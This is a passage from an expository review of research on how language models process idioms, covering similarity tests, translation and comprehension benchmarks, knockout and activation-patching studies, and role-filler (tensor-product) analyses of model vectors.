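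That conclusion is too strong, because a model could store the meaning and still fail the test. Suppose it encodes "grey matter" as the sum of three vectors of equal length at right angles, one for each word and one for the meaning "brain". Suppose also that it encodes "brain" as the meaning vector alone and "silvery material" as the sum of the two word vectors. The cosine between "grey matter" and "brain" is then 1/√3, or 0.58, while the cosine between "grey matter" and "silvery material" is 2/√6, or 0.82. "Grey matter" is closer to the wrong phrase even though its encoding contains the vector for "brain".

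A model passes the test only if the meaning of the whole phrase largely displaces the meanings of its words, as it would if the phrase were a single filler. The results therefore count against a single filler, at least in the layers that He and colleagues averaged, but they leave open an encoding that keeps the words and adds a term for the phrase. The LLaMA2 results are harder to interpret because the model processes text from left to right, so its vector for "grey" cannot reflect the later word "matter". Unless the earlier context suggests the idiom, including that vector in the average pulls the result towards the colour.

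### A score for decomposability

If the parts of an idiom have their own meanings, removing one of them ought to remove part of the meaning. Mi, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis*, built a score for decomposability on this idea. Their procedure uses pairs of sentences, one with an idiom and one with a paraphrase in its place, such as "the rule of thumb" and "the general principle":

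1. Compute a vector for each sentence in a model like BERT, and measure how similar the two are.
2. Hide one word of the idiom and measure the similarity again.
3. Take the size of the change, whether the similarity rose or fell, as that word's contribution.
4. Repeat for each word of the idiom, and combine the contributions, for example by adding them up.

Across 90 idioms, the scores from the best combination of model, layer and formula had a correlation of 0.24 with people's ratings of decomposability (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.40). This figure probably overstates the agreement, because it comes from the best of many combinations.

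To measure grammatical flexibility, they counted how often each idiom occurs on the web in its basic form, with an added adjective or adverb, in the passive and as a noun ("the breaking of her heart"). They counted an idiom as flexible if its uses were spread evenly over these forms. If decomposability makes idioms flexible, more decomposable idioms should be more flexible. But neither the human ratings nor the model's scores for idioms built around a verb were significantly related to flexibility. The correlation for the model's scores was −0.02 over 284 examples. For prepositional idioms such as "in a nutshell" it was −0.24, but these have no verb, so they could hardly have a passive.

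Mi and colleagues present this as a challenge to the hypothesis that decomposability determines flexibility. The result for human ratings fits Tabossi's experiments and the German passives. The model's scores add little, because they seem to measure something other than decomposability. In the paper's worked example, "rule of thumb" is labelled the less decomposable idiom and "food for thought" the more decomposable one, but "rule of thumb" scores 0.210 and "food for thought" 0.032, the reverse of the order expected from the labels.

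The procedure may explain this, because a word can be essential for recognising an idiom without having a meaning of its own. With "bucket" hidden in "he kicked the bucket", a reader no longer knows that anyone died, so "bucket" would get a high score for a meaning it doesn't have. Sentence length may also affect the scores. The example with "rule of thumb" has 18 words and the one with "food for thought" has 30, and hiding one word usually changes a longer sentence less. The measure of flexibility is doubtful too, because it counts adverbs before the verb. "Finally kicked the bucket" would count as a variant, although "finally" doesn't apply to any one part of the idiom.

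In the same paper, Mi and colleagues measured the similarity between sentences with idioms and their paraphrases at 100 stages of training for each of two language models, OLMo-2 and OLMo-3. An idiom's frequency, predictability and decomposability score were all related to this similarity, and all three relations weakened slightly as training went on. Decomposability showed the largest change, but its coefficient was only −0.0010, compared with −0.0008 for frequency and −0.0007 for predictability, on similarities of around 0.9. These differences are too small to show that decomposability drives the learning of idioms, especially as the decomposability scores came from BERT and not from the models in training.

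### Idioms translated word for word

A model's translation of an idiom shows more clearly than a cosine similarity which meaning the model has used. In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) studied transformers trained only to translate from English into Dutch, German, Swedish, Danish, French, Italian or Spanish. They used 37,000 sentences containing 1,482 idioms, whose uses annotators had already labelled as figurative or literal.

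A program classed a translation as word for word if it contained a literal translation of at least one key word of the idiom, usually a noun, and as a paraphrase otherwise. Speakers of each target language checked a sample of 350 sentences and agreed with 75 to 88 per cent of the program's paraphrase labels for figurative uses. They did not judge whether the paraphrases were correct, so the share of good translations may be lower than the share of paraphrases.

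| Use in the English sentence | Word for word | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Figurative | 76–82% | 18–24% |
| Literal | 91–95% | 5–9% |

The ranges cover the seven languages. For most idioms, these models behaved much like a strict role-filler system, in which each word contributes its ordinary meaning. But they paraphrased figurative uses more often than literal ones, so they had learned some exceptions.

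Dankers and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between tokens. When a model paraphrased an idiom, the idiom's words attended more to one another and less to the rest of the sentence than in literal uses. The model also drew less on the idiom's noun while writing the paraphrase. It seems to treat the idiom as a unit, though the individual words were still present as tokens.

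They then tried to remove whatever distinguished these idioms inside the models. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's vectors which figurative idioms it would paraphrase, then deleted the information the classifiers used. On average, 27 to 40 per cent of an idiom's paraphrases turned into word-for-word translations, depending on the language. The Dutch translation of "we don't see eye to eye", for example, changed from a paraphrase meaning "we don't agree" to a literal translation about eyes. However, deleting information about how common the idiom's words are had nearly the same effect, at 27 to 34 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that the paraphrases were easily disrupted, but not that the deleted information was specific to idioms.

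### From too literal to too figurative

Later general-purpose models tend to make the opposite mistake. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tested comprehension instead of translation. Native speakers of 18 languages and dialects, not including English, collected 2,278 idioms and wrote sentences using them figuratively and, where possible, others using them literally. GPT-5 drafted short dialogues, which the native speakers revised. After each text, a model chose the phrase's meaning from four options, which were the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and two wrong answers. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

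| Model | Chinese, Japanese, Russian: figurative / literal | Three medium-resource languages: figurative / literal | Twelve low-resource languages: figurative / literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0 / 35.2 | 97.2 / 76.8 | 86.7 / 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 / 40.2 | 99.2 / 72.1 | 94.8 / 52.9 |
| Mixtral (8×7B) | 79.4 / 67.0 | 57.9 / 80.7 | 35.7 / 60.1 |

In the languages with the most digital text and support, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always recognised figurative uses of idioms, but they usually failed to give the literal meaning when the context called for it. Mixtral, a weaker model overall, did much better on literal uses in those languages.

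The difference seems to come from which meaning a model chooses by default. When Almheiri and colleagues asked for the meaning of an idiom without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the figurative answer by 79 percentage points and GPT-5.2 by 55, while Mixtral showed almost no preference. A model that always chose the figurative meaning would score 100 per cent on figurative uses and zero on literal ones, so the two scores have to be read together.

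The question itself may also push models towards the figurative answer. "What does the phrase mean?" sounds like a request for a definition, and someone could give an idiom's conventional meaning even after reading a literal use of it. In some cases, especially in Japanese, the literal option did not quite fit the sentence. But the wording can't explain the whole gap between models and people. Native speakers who answered a tenth of the questions in nine of the languages averaged 94 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the better of the two proprietary models in each language. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer the newest models, and their successors may not have the same trouble with literal uses.

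### Memorised definitions and matching words

A model can correctly answer a question about an idiom's figurative use without using the sentence around it. Given definitions to choose from and no context, GPT-5.2 chose the right figurative meaning for 97.8 per cent of the Chinese, Japanese and Russian idioms, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 98.8 per cent. Their scores with context are almost the same, so those scores are no evidence that the context helped.

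Almheiri and colleagues also ran a test that they describe as reasoning, in which GPT-5.2 scored 96.4 per cent across all languages and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.0 per cent. The models were given each idiom in context and its meaning in English, then had to pick the figurative meaning from the options. Because the meaning was supplied, this mainly tests whether a model can match one definition to another. Literal uses of idioms are a better test of whether a model uses context, because the memorised definition is then the wrong answer.

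A model can legitimately rely on a memorised definition of an idiom, because people also have to learn what "kick the bucket" means. Memorised definitions fit the part of the second claim that says speakers store whole phrases. However, a recalled definition cannot show whether the words inside the phrase are active, or whether the model could apply the meaning in a sentence that alters the idiom.

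Word overlap causes a different problem, because a model that mostly compares words will do well on a similarity test unless the test holds the words constant. Miletić and Schulte im Walde describe a test by Lang Yu and Allyson Ettinger that included pairs such as "law school" and "school law", which have the same words but different meanings. The correlation between the models' similarity scores and people's ratings was about 0.6 over all the phrases but only about 0.2 for the reversed pairs.

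Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues (2026), in *IdioLink*, designed a search task to separate meaning from wording. It has 107 idioms, each with 100 short documents:

- 40 use the idiom's words literally
- 20 use the idiom figuratively
- 20 replace the idiom with an explanation
- 20 express the same idea in an unrelated text

A model should rank all 60 documents about easing tension above the 40 about frozen water when it is given a sentence in which someone breaks the ice at a party, and do the reverse when the sentence is literal. The score is the share of correct documents among the first 60 for an idiomatic sentence, or the first 40 for a literal one.

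The researchers tested 24 embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for use in search, and no chat models. With ordinary sentence vectors, no instructions and no extra training for the task, the best score was 37.5 per cent. Scores rose sharply when the researchers added an instruction specifying which phrase to focus on and averaged only the vectors for that phrase's tokens. InstructOR-xl, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 23.6 to 59.1 per cent, the highest score of any model without extra training.

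Simple word matching could account for most of the gain, so the gain alone doesn't show that the idiom's meaning was in the model all along, hidden by the sentence vector. For each idiom, 60 documents contain its words, 40 literally and 20 figuratively. Suppose a program finds exactly those documents and puts them in random order. For a literal sentence, two thirds of its first 40 results will be correct on average. For a figurative one, a third of its first 60 will be. As the benchmark has equal numbers of both, the program would average 50 per cent without distinguishing the two readings. Focusing on the phrase gives its words more weight, which could raise a model's score to about that level. InstructOR-xl scores 9 points above it, and only that margin might reflect meaning.

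Tests that only require labelling a use as figurative or literal can be easier than they look. In *IdiomX* (Sharara and Abi Akl, 2026), a benchmark that relies heavily on sentences written by language models, a classifier based on word frequencies reached 86.5 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. RoBERTa reached 92.6 per cent. The word-frequency classifier ignores word order, so it cannot identify who did what, and most of the answers must be predictable from the individual words. RoBERTa also labelled "He kicked the bucket lightly to move it aside" as idiomatic, although the rest of the sentence describes moving a bucket.

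### Why correct answers leave the format open

Perfect scores on both the literal and idiomatic readings would not reveal how a model represents an idiom. Suppose a model always interprets "he kicked the bucket" correctly, whether he is in a hospital or a barn, and never confuses it with "he kicked the pail". It could produce the same answers using a single filler for the phrase, separate words with an added phrase term, or an additive record of the words with a later threshold unit that detects the combination.

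Altered idioms would be a harder test, but they might not settle the question for a transformer either. A person who stored "bit his tongue" as a single unit with no active parts should have trouble with "bit his thirst-swollen tongue". A transformer still has a separate token for "tongue", and its later layers can draw on that token even if some other vector holds the meaning of the whole phrase. To find out which vectors the model uses, researchers have to change them and see whether its interpretation changes.

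## Evidence from interventions: where language models retrieve an idiom's meaning

Two studies from 2025 changed the vectors of small language models while the models processed English idioms. Both found that the figurative meaning becomes available within the first few layers.

### Knockout and patching

Each transformer layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several *heads*, which run in parallel and can each draw on different tokens. The other part, an MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, so researchers can change one output and let the rest of the model run as usual.

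A *knockout* removes the contribution of one part of a model by replacing that part's output with zeros or with its average over many sentences. Suppose that after "He would kick the bucket because he was so", words like "old" and "sick" have a total probability of 0.40. If this drops to 0.10 when one layer's attention output is knocked out, the figurative reading depends on something in that output.

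*Activation patching* replaces the output with one from a different sentence:

1. Run the model on "He would die because he was so" and save the output of every part.
2. Run it on "He would kick the bucket because he was so" and record the probabilities of the next word.
3. Run the second sentence again, but overwrite one output with the saved one.
4. Compare the new probabilities with those from step 2.

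If "old" becomes more likely, the saved output carried information favouring the reading in which he dies. Unlike a knockout, which tests whether the model needs an output, patching tests whether an output is enough to change the result.

### Knocking out the early layers

In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Huang and colleagues (2025, revised for publication in 2026) applied both methods to 245 idioms, chosen because people had rated their literal meanings as plausible. Their main model was Llama 3.2 1B, with one billion parameters. They repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and on two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

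Since "because he was so" has no single correct continuation, they scored sets of words. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote a figurative and a literal paraphrase of each sentence. The set for each reading contains the 20 next words whose probability under this larger model was highest after that reading's paraphrase compared with the other. For "blow his own horn", the figurative set includes "genius" and "winner", and the literal set includes "musician" and "trumpet". The score for a reading is the total probability of the words in its set.

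Some of the sets are poor. The literal paraphrase of "they let him off the hook" is "They removed him from fishing tackle", and the figurative set for "up the creek" includes "new", "long" and "day". Noise like this would normally hide an effect, and it is unlikely to produce the same pattern in the early layers of four models.

Oh and colleagues then replaced the attention and MLP outputs at the idiom's words with averages over all the idiomatic sentences. Replacing attention outputs had the largest effect in layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero), where the figurative score fell by 0.30 and the literal score rose by 0.16. Replacing MLP outputs in the first three layers also lowered the figurative score and raised the literal one. From layer 4 onwards, replacing either output had little or no effect.

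A natural explanation is that early attention brings information about "kick" to the token "bucket", and the MLPs turn the combination into something like "die". Without that step, the vector for "bucket" still represents the ordinary word, so the model reads the phrase literally.

The MLP in layer 0 was important for every kind of sentence, but layer 1 was more important for the idioms than for either of their paraphrases. "Kick the container" has the same grammar as "kick the bucket", so the extra effect in layer 1 can't come only from joining a verb to its object.

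Oh and colleagues also conclude that the early layers suppress the literal reading, but their results could occur without suppression. The probabilities of all next words add up to 1, so making "old" and "sick" more likely makes other words less likely. A layer that only promoted the figurative reading would therefore lower the literal score, and removing that layer would raise the score again.

They then knocked out the attention heads one at a time and picked the 20 whose removal most weakened the figurative reading. Eighteen of these are in layers 0 to 3. Copying the outputs of these heads and of the early MLPs from an idiomatic sentence into its literal paraphrase raised the figurative score by 0.17 and lowered the literal score by 0.29. Copying random components changed almost nothing. However, 16 of the 20 random heads were in layer 4 or later, where changes at the idiom's words have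 little effect. The comparison confirms that the early layers matter, but random heads from those same layers would have been a better test of whether these 20 matter more than other early heads.

The effect also varied a lot between idioms, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.58, so it was probably absent or reversed for some of them. These deviations are surprisingly large for changes in probability, which is a reason to trust the direction of the effects more than their exact size.

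### Two routes to the next word

Information about the idiom can affect the next word only if it reaches the last token, "so". It can get there through the tokens in between or by attention directly from "so" to the idiom. Oh and colleagues compared the vectors at several tokens with vectors for the two paraphrases. After layer 4, the vector at "because" became closer to the figurative paraphrase than to the literal one. They therefore proposed that one route runs through "because" and favours the figurative reading, while a direct route favours the literal one.

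To test the route through "because", they replaced that token's vector with the one from a paraphrase. To test the direct route, they instead replaced the vectors of the idiom's words and restored the original values at "because". The table gives the largest change in each score across all layers.

| What they overwrote | With the figurative paraphrase | With the literal paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
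| "because" | figurative +0.17, literal −0.09 | figurative −0.10, literal +0.13 |
| the idiom, with "because" restored | figurative +0.20, literal −0.25 | figurative −0.10, literal +0.10 |

If the direct route carries mostly literal information, overwriting it with the literal paraphrase should change little, and overwriting it with the figurative one should change a lot. The bottom row fits this prediction well. By the same reasoning, the literal paraphrase should have had the larger effect at "because", but the two paraphrases had similar effects there. The patching therefore gives better evidence that the direct route favors the literal meaning than that the other route favors the figurative one. The evidence for the second claim comes mainly from comparing vectors.

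"Direct" is also a loose description. The experiment did not block information from passing through "he" and "was", the words between "because" and "so". It does show that the literal reading can reach the end of the sentence without going through "because".

### How an earlier sentence changes the reading

Oh and colleagues also put a sentence before the idiom to settle its meaning. "His breath rattled after every step" suggests he is dying, and "The vending machine ate his coins" suggests he is kicking something. They kept only cases where the context shifted the model towards the right reading, so the results describe how the model uses context when it succeeds.

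Knocking out the MLP in layer 1 lowered the figurative score by up to 0.33 even after a literal context. The model apparently still retrieves the figurative meaning when the context calls for the literal one. After a figurative context, the same kind of knockout in the early layers had a larger effect, up to 0.62, so context has some influence from the start.

In layers 3 to 7, by contrast, removing attention after a literal context raised the figurative score and lowered the literal one, so these layers seem to correct the early retrieval. Oh and colleagues also gave the idiom's tokens information from the opposite context while leaving the rest of the tokens' processing unchanged. This shifted the interpretation mainly in layers 2 to 6, although replacing a figurative context also had an effect in layer 0.

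GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse on literal uses of idioms than on figurative ones, perhaps partly because early layers automatically retrieve the figurative meaning and later layers have to override it. But both models are far larger than any that Oh and colleagues examined, and nobody has shown that they work the same way.

### From "a piece of cake" to "easy"

The next word a model predicts is an indirect measure of how the model represents a phrase's meaning. Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, used a more direct measure in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. At each layer, Gomes computed the cosine similarity between the final token's vector in "That was a piece of cake" and the one in "That was easy". For comparison, Gomes replaced one word of the idiom at a time with a closely related word, as in "a slice of cake" or "a piece of pie".

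By layer 4, the similarity was about 0.6 for the idiom and below 0.45 for the altered phrases. The gap did not widen after that. The interaction contrast uses phrases similar to these altered ones, but it would also need "a slice of pie", in which both words are changed.

To find out which connections between words produce this advantage, Gomes tested them individually:

1. Start with the full model running on the idiom.
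2. Choose one connection into or out of an attention head, and feed it the values from an altered phrase.
3. If the similarity to "That was easy" changes by less than a small threshold, usually 0.004 to 0.008, leave the altered values in place. Otherwise restore the original ones.
4. Repeat for the remaining connections.

The connections that keep their original values are the *circuit* for the idiom. For "a piece of cake", all the circuit's connections between words were in layers 0 to 2, but the idiom didn't pull ahead of the altered phrases until layer 3. The model seems to gather information from the words, then turn it into the figurative meaning, mostly by processing the last token on its own. Nearly all the circuit was at the idiom's last word, which makes sense because the model processes text from left to right, and at "piece" nothing yet indicates that "cake" will follow.

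Gomes did this for eight idioms and found that some attention heads recur across idioms. Head 0 in layer 2 contributed to six of the eight, and giving it values from an altered phrase lowered the similarity by 0.09 to 0.20. Gomes calls such heads "Idiom Heads", but the evidence may not justify the name. Gemma 2 2B has only eight heads per layer, so a few of the 24 heads in the first three layers are likely to recur by chance. The study also didn't include familiar literal phrases such as "brush your teeth", which might use the same heads.

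Two of the eight comparisons have a further problem, because the idiom and its paraphrase share a verb. "You missed the boat" was paraphrased as "You missed the opportunity", and "He faced the music" as "He faced the consequences". Replacing "missed" with "skipped" in the idiom removes the shared verb, which could lower the two sentences' similarity even if the model didn't know the idiom.

### How one head connects "bucket" with "kicked"

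An attention head computes a *query* vector from the current token and a *key* vector from each token it can draw on. The dot product of a query and a key is a score, and the higher the score, the more information the head passes from the key's token to the query's token. In "He kicked the bucket", the relevant query comes from "bucket" and the key from "kicked". Gomes computed these scores for head 0 in layer 2.

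| Words compared | "kicked the bucket" | "hit the sack" |
|---|---|---|
| The idiom's own verb and noun | 72 | 81 |
| The same verb with a related noun ("buckets", "pail"; "sacks", "bag") | 66 | 50 |
| The same noun with a related verb ("booted", "punched"; "struck", "shot") | 28 | 34 |
| The same noun with the other idiom's verb | 50 ("hit", "bucket") | 14 ("kicked", "sack") |

The last row tests whether the head uses a general signal for "part of an idiom". If it did, "bucket" should score as high with "hit" as with "kicked", since both verbs belong to idioms. The mismatched pairs score only 50 and 14. Across four idioms with the same grammar, Gomes found that matching pairs scored from 70 to 81 and mismatched pairs from 0 to 50. Gomes concludes that the idioms share a head but that each has its own direction in the head's query and key vectors. We would expect this if the model has to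 learn each idiom separately.

The scores also contain an interaction between the words. If each word contributed a fixed amount, 72 − 50 − 14 + 81 would be zero, but it is 89. An attention head multiplies the query by the key in a dot product, so it can respond to a particular pair of words in a way that an additive encoding can't.

But this head hardly distinguishes "bucket" from "pail". Transformers normally divide each score by the square root of the query vector's length, so by 16 here, and then raise e to the result. If the table gives the scores before this division, replacing the noun reduces the weight on "kicked" by a factor of e^(6/16), or about 1.5, while replacing the verb reduces it by a factor of e^(44/16), or about 16. So some other part of the model must prevent "kick the pail" from meaning "die". The same head is far more selective about the noun in "faced the music", where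 replacing "music" with "musical" or "songs" lowers the score from 81 to −3.

Changing "the" to "a" or "this" in "kicked the bucket" also affected how strongly some heads connected "bucket" with "kicked". Gomes calls this "augmented reception", meaning that early processing of one word in an idiom makes the others more receptive to each other in later layers. This would let the model treat "kicked a bucket" differently from the idiom.

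### Recalling an idiom's last word

The idea that models retrieve idioms early predates these experiments. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) gave models 814 idioms with the last word removed, such as "make a mountain out of a". They excluded idioms with fewer than four words, such as "kick the bucket", and idioms whose ending a model could guess from part of the phrase. GPT-2 completed 45 to 48 per cent of the idioms correctly, depending on its size, and BERT 28 to 38 per cent.

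They then converted the vectors in each layer into probabilities for the missing word, as the model normally does only after the last layer. When a model knew the idiom, the right word first rose from a rank in the thousands to near the top, while its probability stayed close to zero. In the upper layers, its probability rose steeply to more than 0.6. For ordinary text and for idioms the model didn't know, the predicted word's final probability was about 0.2, and the rise in rank was less distinct from the rise in probability.

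Knockouts in GPT-2 confirmed that the early layers matter. In the first ten layers, zeroing most of an MLP's contributions often changed the predicted word, but in the upper layers it rarely did. In the first layer, it changed the prediction for all 100 idioms tested, though damage that severe would probably disrupt most predictions.

Haviv and colleagues measured recall of an idiom's wording, not its meaning. A model can predict "molehill" without representing what the idiom means, just as a person can finish a proverb she doesn't understand. Haviv and colleagues also found the same two phases when models completed memorised facts, so the process is not specific to idioms.

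### Merging tokens into words

Interpreting an idiom is similar to interpreting an ordinary word that a model's tokeniser splits into pieces. Llama 2's tokeniser, for instance, splits "northeastern" into four tokens, none of which means "north" or "east". If models look up an idiom as a unit, they may use the same mechanism that combines the pieces of such words.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this machinery with patching in Llama 2 7B. They split words that are normally a single token and compared a late layer's vectors for the split and intact versions. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or". In pairs like this, they then copied the attention output of layer 1 from the successful word, the one with the higher similarity, into the failed one. On average, this moved the result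 53 per cent of the way to the successful word.

In other pairs, the two words shared their first piece, as in "folder" and "food". Copying the attention output then moved the result only 1 per cent of the way, while copying the MLP output moved it 53 per cent. So attention carries information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP combines the two. Oh and colleagues propose the same process for idioms, and it starts in the same layer in both studies, although the models differ in depth. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in all twelve models they tested, but they could study only words that also exist as single tokens.

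They also scaled the MLP's output up and down and found that the quality of the merged word changed smoothly, which they take as evidence against a discrete lookup. However, scaling the output after the MLP has computed it can't show whether units inside the MLP switch on at a threshold. Other evidence suggests that some do. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports many single units in early layers that are active for a particular two-word compound but inactive when either word appears in a different pair. These units respond to compounds as the thresholded unit in the worked example responded to "kick the bucket".

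The merging may erase information about the separate pieces. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to identify nearby tokens from a single vector in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last token of a name like "Star Wars" or of a split word, the classifiers' accuracy on the preceding token, and even on the last token itself, fell quickly in the early layers, which did not happen at other tokens.

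Feucht and colleagues suggest that models have an implicit vocabulary of such units, and they mention "break a leg" as a possible entry, but they tested the effect on names and split words. When they used the effect to extract units from text, fewer than half of the sequences they recovered from Llama 2 were words or names, and they missed nearly all of the words they were looking for. If idioms undergo the same erasure, the last token's vector would come to resemble a single filler for the phrase. The earlier tokens would still have their own vectors, so later layers could recover the words from those.

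A model also need not store a unit in one fixed place. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes the inner lexicon of language models as "soft", because a model combines several vectors to form a word and may retrieve the same word in more than one layer. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found separate attention heads for copying text token by token and for copying whole words or names. The two kinds work in parallel, so a model can treat something as a unit and still use its pieces.

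### What the lookup leaves in place

These studies suggest that a model recognises a familiar combination of words in its first few layers and adds the figurative meaning to the vector of the last word. The literal reading remains available and can still affect the model's next word. This is closer to the configuration hypothesis about human listeners than to the long word model, because the model starts with the ordinary words and retains them after recognising the phrase.

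It also counts against an encoding in which a single filler replaces the words of an idiom. Two other possibilities from the algebra remain: an extra term for the phrase, and a later stage that detects the combination. These are hard to tell apart in a transformer because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Once an MLP has detected "kick" and "bucket" together and added the vector for "die", that vector is an extra term for every later layer.

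The results support the second claim for language models, but the evidence for the part about active words is incomplete. Oh and colleagues chose idioms with plausible literal meanings and sentences that could continue either way, conditions that strongly favor the survival of a literal reading. Having two competing readings also differs from using a word's literal meaning within the figurative reading, as a reader must do with "bit his thirst-swollen tongue". Patching the token "tongue" in such a sentence would directly test whether a model does this, but neither study included idioms altered in this way.

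### Small models and artificial sentences

Oh and colleagues used one sentence frame for nearly everything, and Gomes used one short sentence per idiom. Both studies covered only English. Oh and colleagues divided all interpretations into figurative and literal, although "break the ice" can figuratively mean either starting a conversation or easing tension.

Interventions can also create artefacts, because replacing one vector and leaving the others unchanged can put the model in a state that no real sentence would produce. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that patching may activate normally dormant pathways, and recommends varying the words and sentence frames. Two methods and five models give consistent results, so the early retrieval is unlikely to be purely an artefact. The route through "because" is more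 doubtful, since it depends on a word that happens to be in the template.

The largest model in either study has 8 billion parameters, and there appears to be no published knockout or patching study of idioms in a larger one. The closest experiment is by Almheiri and colleagues, who tested their multilingual idioms on only Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen-3 4B. They added a vector to the residual stream that pushed the model towards either recalling memorised answers or reasoning from the text. Both directions improved accuracy on idioms, with recall often helping slightly more. Almheiri and colleagues suggest that memorised meanings serve as "sense anchors", and that the model then uses context to choose among them. But the average gains were under 1.3 percentage points, and they chose the best layer separately for each language and task, which can make random variation look like a small gain.

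Results from small models don't always hold for larger ones. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used patching to test whether Qwen3 models use the last word of the previous line to choose a rhyme. The effect was close to zero at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but reached 0.48 at 4 billion and 0.74 at 32 billion. Larger models might likewise process idioms in ways that a one-billion-parameter model does not.

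Larger models may also depend less on having memorised the phrase. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) compared models across six languages and found that they understood idioms better when they had memorised them, but that larger models did not consistently memorise more idioms. In Chinese, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-v3 were highly accurate even on idioms they had not memorised. Looking up a stored phrase early on can't explain those answers, so the models must sometimes work out an idiom's meaning from its words or its context.

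## Evidence for role-filler structure inside language models

To understand a sentence, a reader or a language model has to keep track of who did what to whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks could not represent such structure properly, which prompted Smolensky to develop TPRs. Their argument rested mainly on *systematicity*, the way some abilities come together. For example, anyone who knows English and understands "cats chase dogs" also understands "dogs chase cats". We would expect this if the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts in different positions, but it would look like a coincidence if each thought were a pattern of activity without parts.

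*Systematicity redux* presents their challenge as a dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a language of thought, a system of mental symbols with its own grammar, they are no alternative to the theory that the mind works with such symbols. According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some supporters of neural networks answered that the regularities were not genuine. Smolensky instead tried to meet the challenge with networks that differed from traditional symbol systems.

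### Replacing, implementing or approximating symbols

McCoy and colleagues describe three positions in this debate. *Eliminativists* hold that networks can replace symbols altogether, so symbolic theories are at best rough descriptions and sometimes misleading. *Implementationalists* hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one. Smolensky's position, *limitivism*, is that networks come close to being symbol systems but never fully become them.

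Idioms don't violate systematicity, which concerns how words combine, not which words a person knows. Someone can learn "kick the bucket" without learning "spill the beans", just as she can learn "cat" without learning "dog". But idioms may help distinguish an exact symbol system from a network that is only approximately symbolic. An exact symbol system needs an explicit entry or rule for each idiom, while the network could encode an idiom as a small departure from an otherwise regular encoding.

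### Replacing a network's vectors with a TPR

To find out whether trained networks contain role-filler structure that nobody built into them, McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER:

1. Choose a network, and guess which fillers and roles its vectors encode. For the list Q M Z, the fillers might be the letters and the roles "first", "second" and "third".
2. Give each filler and each role a vector, and encode every input as a linearly transformed TPR.
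3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors and the transformation until the encodings are as close as possible to the network's own vectors for the same inputs.
4. Take new inputs, replace the network's vectors with the TPR encodings, and let the rest of the network run as usual.
5. Count how often the output is still correct.

The rest of the network receives a TPR encoding for the first time in step 4. If it still gives the right answers, the encoding must contain the information it needs in a form it can use.

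In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained ten small networks to reverse lists of up to six letters. They then fitted TPRs in which a letter's role was its distance from both ends of the list. When these TPRs replaced the original vectors, even the worst of the ten networks reversed 99.98 per cent of new lists correctly. Counting positions only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked poorly, which makes sense because the output has to begin with the last letter. The networks failed when every letter had the same role, which amounts to a bag of words.

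So the method can fail, which makes its successes informative. It can also detect the absence of structure. When the networks learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order is irrelevant, the bag of words became a fairly good approximation.

The method goes back to *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018). The paper studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. It found that role-filler encodings could replace the vectors of networks that copied strings of digits. If the network read the digits from left to right, roles based on distance from both ends gave over 99 per cent accuracy. If it grouped the digits into a tree, only roles based on positions in the tree worked well. The results for language were much weaker. For four networks trained on natural sentences, a bag of words, which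 ignores word order, was nearly as good as any structured scheme on most tasks. Such networks might not have reliably distinguished "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

### Role-filler structure in seven language models

Language models have no single vector for a whole sentence, so McCoy and colleagues first studied the vector for the full stop, which can include information about everything before it. They trained separate decoders to reconstruct the sentence from this vector alone, then replaced the vector with TPR encodings. They did this for seven models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b.

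For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", TPRs with the roles of subject, verb and object let the decoders reconstruct every sentence. For lists of nouns, TPRs with roles based on distance from both ends of the list worked about as well as the models' own vectors. Roles that depended on the preceding noun worked much less well, even though there were 301 of them and only 12 roles based on distance. This is some evidence against one possible repair for idioms, in which the role of "bucket" depends on its neighbours.

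McCoy and colleagues also used longer sentences with passives, relative clauses and more than one verb. On these sentences, roles based on word order did much better than roles based on grammar, such as "adjective of the subject". This remained true when they trained the decoders to produce a diagram of the sentence's grammar instead of the sentence itself. The vector for the full stop therefore seems mainly to record which word came where.

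Decoding a sentence from a vector does not show that the model itself uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues addressed this with GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks:

- doing arithmetic
- drawing conclusions from two premises
- predicting the output of short Python programs
- turning active sentences into passive ones
- changing past tense to present tense
- turning statements into questions

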